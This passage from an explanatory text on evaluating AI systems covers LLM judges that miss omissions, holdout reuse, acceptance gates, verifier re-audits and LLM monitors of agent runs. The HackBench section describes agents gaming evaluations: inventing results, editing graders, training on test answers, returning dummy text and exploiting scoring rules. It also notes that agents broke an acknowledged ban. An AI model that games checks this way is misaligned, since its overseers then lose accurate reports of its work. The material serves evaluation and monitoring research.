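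The judges' main weakness was that they often missed omissions, and more notes could not have revealed this. Fox and colleagues measured how often a judge scored a flawed note below the same note without the flaw, counting ties as half. When the error was something added or altered, eight judge designs did so 79% to 94% of the time. When the error was an omission, such as a missing allergy, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. If a team optimised its note-writing software against one of these judges, the software could start to leave out allergies, and the same judge would probably miss this on held-out notes too.

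Fox and colleagues also ran two of the designs with another company's model as the judge, and it still did far worse on omissions (55% and 68%) than on additions and alterations (95% and 96%). Asking the original judge eight times and combining the answers improved results by about four points on average.

It helped more to change the question, so that the judge first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether each one appeared in the note. One version of this method flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and 6.2% of clean notes, compared with 8.3% and 6.5% for the best of the eight designs. This version used the prompt that had raised so many false alarms. GEPA had written the instruction to list the facts, but the judge could not follow it properly until the researchers let it reason before answering. They chose the threshold for a flag after seeing results, so the figures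 may slightly overstate how well the method works, and it still misses most omissions. Fox works at Composo, which runs judges of this kind in production.

Held-out cases from the same source may also differ from the cases a product handles. None of the thresholds that Fox and colleagues had set on their benchmark carried over to 261 real notes from commercial products.

### How repeated use wears out a held-out set

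When a team uses a held-out result to decide what to try next, the system can start to adapt to the held-out cases. The statistical analysis therefore depends on whether the team chose its candidates before seeing any results.

If it fixed *m* candidates in advance and tests them all on *n* cases, then with 95% probability every measured pass rate is within

√(ln(40*m*)/(2*n*))

of the true one.

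| Candidates fixed in advance | Largest likely error on 1,000 cases |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 points |
| 1,000 | 7.3 points |
| 1,000,000 | 9.4 points |

The error grows so slowly with the number of candidates that you can compare a very large number of them on one held-out set, provided that nobody uses the results to design new candidates.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst who used the same held-out set to choose attributes and to measure accuracy. They generated cases with 10,000 numerical attributes each and labelled every case at random, so no method could predict more than 50% of labels correctly in the long run. They put 10,000 cases in a training set and another 10,000 in the held-out set. The analyst kept the attributes that correlated at least slightly with the label, and in the same direction,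 in both sets, then predicted each label by a vote of 500 of these attributes. Measured accuracy on the held-out set was over 63%.

About 500 of the 10,000 attributes pass such a filter by chance. Each has a held-out correlation of only about 0.015 with the label, but because all 500 correlations favour the right answer, together they produce an error of 13 percentage points. If the analyst had instead fixed 10,000 classifiers in advance and tested them all, the largest likely error under the formula would have been 2.5 points.

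One remedy is to reveal less, for example by having the held-out check report only "accept" or "reject". Twenty such results have about a million possible sequences (2^20), so a given search procedure can end with at most about a million different candidates. The error limit is then the one for a million fixed candidates, 9.4 points on 1,000 cases. A check that reports exact scores allows far more possible sequences, so its guarantee is much weaker.

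Dwork and colleagues' own method, Thresholdout, lets an analyst reuse a held-out set many times:

1. Score the candidate on the training cases and on the held-out cases.
2. If the two scores are close, for example within four percentage points, report only the training score.
3. If they are further apart, report the held-out score with some random noise added, and take one off a budget.
4. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

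The method also adds noise to the threshold. On the random labels, it prevented the false gain, though its reported accuracy could be off by up to four points. When 20 attributes were actually related to the label, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

In theory, the number of questions that Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number of overfitted candidates grows no faster than the square of that size. But the constants are so large that the theorem requires about 69 million held-out cases to answer 1,000 questions to within five points with a budget of ten. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their experiment and wrote that the values in the proof are not meant for direct use. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a stricter separation, in which a scientist explores freely on one set of data and uses the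 held-out set only for yes-or-no confirmation before publishing.

Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt's Ladder (2015) applies a similar idea to competition leaderboards. It changes a competitor's displayed score only when a new entry beats their previous best by a clear margin. With a margin of one percentage point, the displayed score can rise at most 100 times, however many entries the competitor submits. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014, since revised), by Dwork's group, explains that the Ladder's guarantee depends on the length of the shortest description of everything the leaderboard has revealed.

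In practice, reusing a held-out set often causes much less overfitting than in the simulation. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had reused for most of a decade. Models scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new photographs, but those that had done better on the old set generally did better on the new one. This suggests that scores fell because the new photographs were harder rather than because researchers had tuned their models to the old ones. The same year, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings in over a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

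These results are reassuring about people who submit a few entries a day, but less so about automated searches, which can test hundreds of candidates and, like Arcadia's agents, may resubmit the same work to profit from noise. Small samples add to the risk. In a later experiment, Fox and colleagues used 45 consultations to generate prompts with GEPA and 20 others to accept or reject them. The winning prompt scored 5.2 points higher than the original on those 20. On 47 further consultations, set aside before the search and used only once, it scored 2.3 points lower. The loss may be due to chance, but a true gain of more than 2.7 points is unlikely. Even the earlier gain was unconvincing, since the new prompt had beaten the original on eight pairs of notes and lost on three.

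### Acceptance gates

An acceptance gate is a rule that a new version must satisfy before it replaces the current one. The shop's tool had a simple gate that accepted any prompt with a higher average.

Teams can add a limit for each *slice*, a subset of cases scored separately, such as a region, a patient group or a type of request. They then reject any version whose score falls by more than the limit on any slice, however good its average. The hidden tests in *ParetoRSI-Gym* show why slice limits matter. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, as Claude Opus 5 chose its training data. The researchers picked the "best round" by the scores that Claude Opus 5 could see.

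| Hidden test | Before | Best round | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 65.3 | 61.0 | 58.7 |
| Science | 31.9 | 33.3 | 30.1 |
| Medicine | 39.4 | 43.7 | 40.8 |
| Finance | 24.5 | 24.5 | 22.7 |
| Code | 65.0 | 71.9 | 70.5 |
| Average | 45.2 | 46.9 | 44.5 |

In the best round, the average rose by 1.7 points while mathematics fell by 4.4. A limit of a two-point drop in any subject would have ruled out this model. Whether to accept the loss depends on what the model is for. A team that mainly wants help with code might accept it, but with a limit in place, somebody at least has to make that decision. A similar limit on regional losses would have helped the wildfire project, where the model had a tiny lead in the global score but did much worse in the boreal forests.

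Slice limits need a lot of data. Suppose a system passes 80% of cases in each of ten slices, and the team tests every version on 100 fresh cases per slice. If a new version is exactly as good as the old one, there is still a more than 80% chance that at least one slice will appear to fall by more than five percentage points. With 1,000 cases per slice, the chance is about one in 40. Running both versions on the same cases also reduces the noise. A no-regression rule is even more likely to reject an equally good version when outputs vary from run to run, because one newly failed test is enough for rejection.

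A gate can also test whether an apparent gain is real. In the AutoBenchmark experiments by Li and colleagues, an agent tried to write tasks that other models would fail. Models scored lower on the fifth version of one benchmark than on any earlier version, but an LLM judge found that even a better model could not fairly solve its tasks. The loop returned to the third version, the hardest that had passed every check, and by the eighth version it had produced a harder benchmark that also passed. The loop lost little progress by rejecting a bad version because it had kept the earlier ones.

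Before a release, people can compare the old and new versions without knowing which is which. If people truly prefer the new version 55% of the time, a team needs about 780 comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. For a true preference of 60%, it needs about 190. The overall result can also hide poor performance in some conversations. Suppose people prefer the shop's optimised prompt in 60% of easy conversations and 10% of hard ones. If 90% of conversations are easy, the prompt wins 55% of all comparisons. The shop would have to count the votes on hard conversations separately to learn that customers with hard problems were worse off. People may also vote for flattering answers, as OpenAI's users did.

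Some failures appear only in real use, so a team can release a new version to a few customers first and decide beforehand what would make it withdraw the release. The shop might try a new prompt on 100 conversations and go back to the old one if three or fewer reach a member of staff. The corrected prompt hands over about 10% of conversations, so the shop would wrongly withdraw an equally good prompt less than 1% of the time. The optimised prompt hands over about 1%, so the shop would withdraw it 98% of the time, but by then about nine customers would have missed a handover they needed.

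Rollback works only if the earlier version is still available and was acceptable. In *ParetoRSI-Gym*, the round with the best visible score was not the last in seven of the nine combinations of agent and model, which is a good reason to keep every version. OpenAI's rollback restored a model that was also too flattering.

A gate that runs after every change becomes part of what the search optimises. The 20 consultations in Fox and colleagues' experiment were an acceptance gate, and the winning prompt passed it partly by luck. The result on the 47 consultations was trustworthy because the search had not depended on them.

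### Auditing a verifier again after optimisation

Many gates rely on a verifier, a program or model that checks one requirement. Optimisation changes the outputs the verifier checks, so an audit done beforehand may no longer be valid. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) shows that a careless second audit can also mislead.

In one experiment, a model answers school mathematics questions, and an answer succeeds only if it is correct and in the required format. A verifier checks the format alone. An engineer might audit this verifier by measuring how often it scores a successful answer above a failed one, counting ties as half. For a perfect format verifier, the result is

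1 − *q*/2,

where *q* is the share of failed answers that nevertheless have the right format. Before training, *q* was 0.16, because most failures had a bad format, and the formula gives 0.92. After training, almost every answer had the right format and the remaining failures were mostly wrong answers, about which a format verifier has no information. With *q* at 0.96, the perfect verifier's audit score is 0.52, little better than a coin toss. The verifier has not changed, but its own kind of failure has almost disappeared from the sample.

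The same low score can also mean that the verifier has failed. In an engine-design task, one search without suitable limits produced designs that the verifier rated as almost certainly feasible (0.9999), but only 1.8% of them were feasible. The overall audit score doesn't distinguish this case from the harmless one, so the engineer has to test the verifier on outputs that break its own requirement.

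Failures of a particular type become harder to find as the system improves. If only 4% of failed answers have a bad format, the engineer must label about 1,250 failed answers to find 50 of them. Keeping failures from before the optimisation and adding them to the audit takes less labelling.

An engineer who misreads the low score may retrain a verifier that was working. Cieślak and Łubiński tested this with programs for processing heart signals, which had to stay within a device's limits on time and memory. Their original verifiers perfectly separated programs that met the limits from those that didn't, scoring 1.000. They then retrained the verifiers on fresh outputs from optimised models, labelled only by overall success. The verifiers' scores on this task fell by 0.09 to 0.12 for one type of verifier and by 0.43 to 0.48 for another. When the retrained verifiers helped to choose the best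 of 16 programs, the share of choices that broke the limits rose by 1.1 to 5.5 percentage points.

Correct labels did not always prevent the damage. In one of four settings, the verifier's score fell by 0.235 even though the labels recorded exactly whether each program met the limits, because the fresh outputs contained too few programs that failed to meet them. Mixing in an equal number of outputs from before the optimisation kept the score at 1.000 in all four settings.

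Cieślak and Łubiński did not retrain a verifier the size of a large language model, and the heart-signal results come from a single benchmark. But the formula applies to verifiers of any size, whenever a team judges a check on one requirement by how well it predicts overall success. The furniture shop could avoid the problem by keeping the conversation in which a customer wrote "you've taken the money twice", along with other missed handovers, and using them every time it audits its handover test.

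### Monitors that read the record of a run

Agents that alter the evaluation or copy answers leave evidence in the record of their commands. Few people have time to read these records, so teams use a language model as a monitor to look for cheating. Li and colleagues built HackBench to measure how well such monitors work. It contains 169 transcripts of research runs, each with at least one command that raised the score without doing the intended work. The median transcript has 264 commands, one of them an offence, and over a million characters. The monitor must identify every offending command by its number.

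Li and colleagues scored each monitor by F1, the measure used in the clinical study of symptoms, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Monitor | F1 | Offending commands found | Accusations that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.88 | 73% | 70% |
| Muse Wonder | 61.47 | 65% | 68% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.99 | 69% | 55% |
| GLM-5.2 | 32.33 | 33% | 37% |

The other four models scored between 39 and 53. The figures are averages over transcripts, so F1 can't be calculated exactly from the other two columns. A monitor that finds the one offending command but also wrongly flags another gets an F1 of 67 for that transcript. This would still be very useful to a person, who could check two commands instead of 264. Missed commands are a bigger problem, since even the best monitor missed, on average, over a quarter of the offending commands in a transcript.

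Li and colleagues divide the offences into two types. *General* exploits would work on almost any task. They include inventing a results file, editing the grading program, training on the test answers and deleting unfavourable runs. A monitor can detect these with little information about the research.

*Task-specific* exploits take advantage of how one task measures success, and recognising them requires knowing what real progress on that task looks like. Li and colleagues give several examples:

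- In a task on serving a language model to many users, the score counts speed but not the quality of the answers. One agent returned dummy text, which raised the measured speed from 844 to 1,238 tokens per second.
- In a task on predicting video of moving digits, most of each frame is black. A nearly black prediction can therefore score better than a real prediction that puts the digits slightly out of place.
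- In a task on controlling a simulated hopping robot, a robot that stands still without falling collects about 1,000 points per attempt.

None of these requires a suspicious command. An agent can use the same commands to train and save a model that predicts black frames as it would use for a good model. Protecting the grading program wouldn't help either, because the agent doesn't modify it.

It isn't always clear what counts as a task-specific exploit. One task asks for an image classifier that learns new classes without forgetting old ones. Li and colleagues count it as an exploit to use a frozen, pretrained network and compare each image with the average of each class. This scores about as well as a published method because a network that isn't trained further can't forget the old classes. Another researcher might call it a sensible baseline that shows the task is too easy. METR had a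 similar difficulty with the NanoGPT speedrun, where the maintainer was more lenient about some of the agents' tricks. A monitor therefore needs a written account of the task's purpose and the shortcuts that defeat it, which is part of an account of how the system fails.

HackBench's published scores combine the two types, so they don't show whether monitors miss task-specific exploits more often. That is a reasonable guess, but it still needs to be tested.

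The benchmark also can't show how often a monitor would accuse an honest agent, because every transcript contains an offence. In 128 of the 169 transcripts, a language model inserted the offence afterwards and adjusted the later output to match, and real agents may cheat in other ways. The other 41 contain natural offences, but GPT-5.6 Sol screened the records for candidates, so offences that it overlooked are missing. Li and colleagues inserted offences partly because their agents rarely cheated when the instructions explicitly forbade it. Such a ban is easy to add and worth including, although PostTrainBench's agents broke one that they had acknowledged.

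### Which check catches which gap

Each check in the table misses some kinds of specification gap.

| Check | Catches | Misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cases, same scoring rule | Memorised cases and lucky scores | Faults in the rule itself | Fresh cases, which wear out with reuse |
| A different measure, format or judge | Errors peculiar to the original rule | Blind spots that both share | Building and validating a second measure |
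| Limits on each slice | Losses that the average hides | Groups that nobody thought to separate | Hundreds of cases per slice, and some false rejections |
| No-regression rule | Loss of abilities that have a test | Abilities without a test, and wrong labels | Some good versions rejected because of noise |
| Blind comparison by people | Faults that readers notice but no metric covers | Pleasant faults such as flattery, and rare failures | Hundreds of comparisons per release |
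| Limited release with rollback | Failures in real use that change a tracked signal | Slow harms and harms that nobody measures | Harm to the first customers |
| Repeated audit of a verifier | Outputs that the verifier has begun to misjudge | Requirements that the verifier never covered | Labelled outputs, including old failures |
| Impossible test cases | Leaked answers | Agents that copy selectively | Very little |
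| Monitor that reads the run's record | Tampering, invented results and copied answers | Many exploits, probably including those that look like normal progress | People's time to check accusations |
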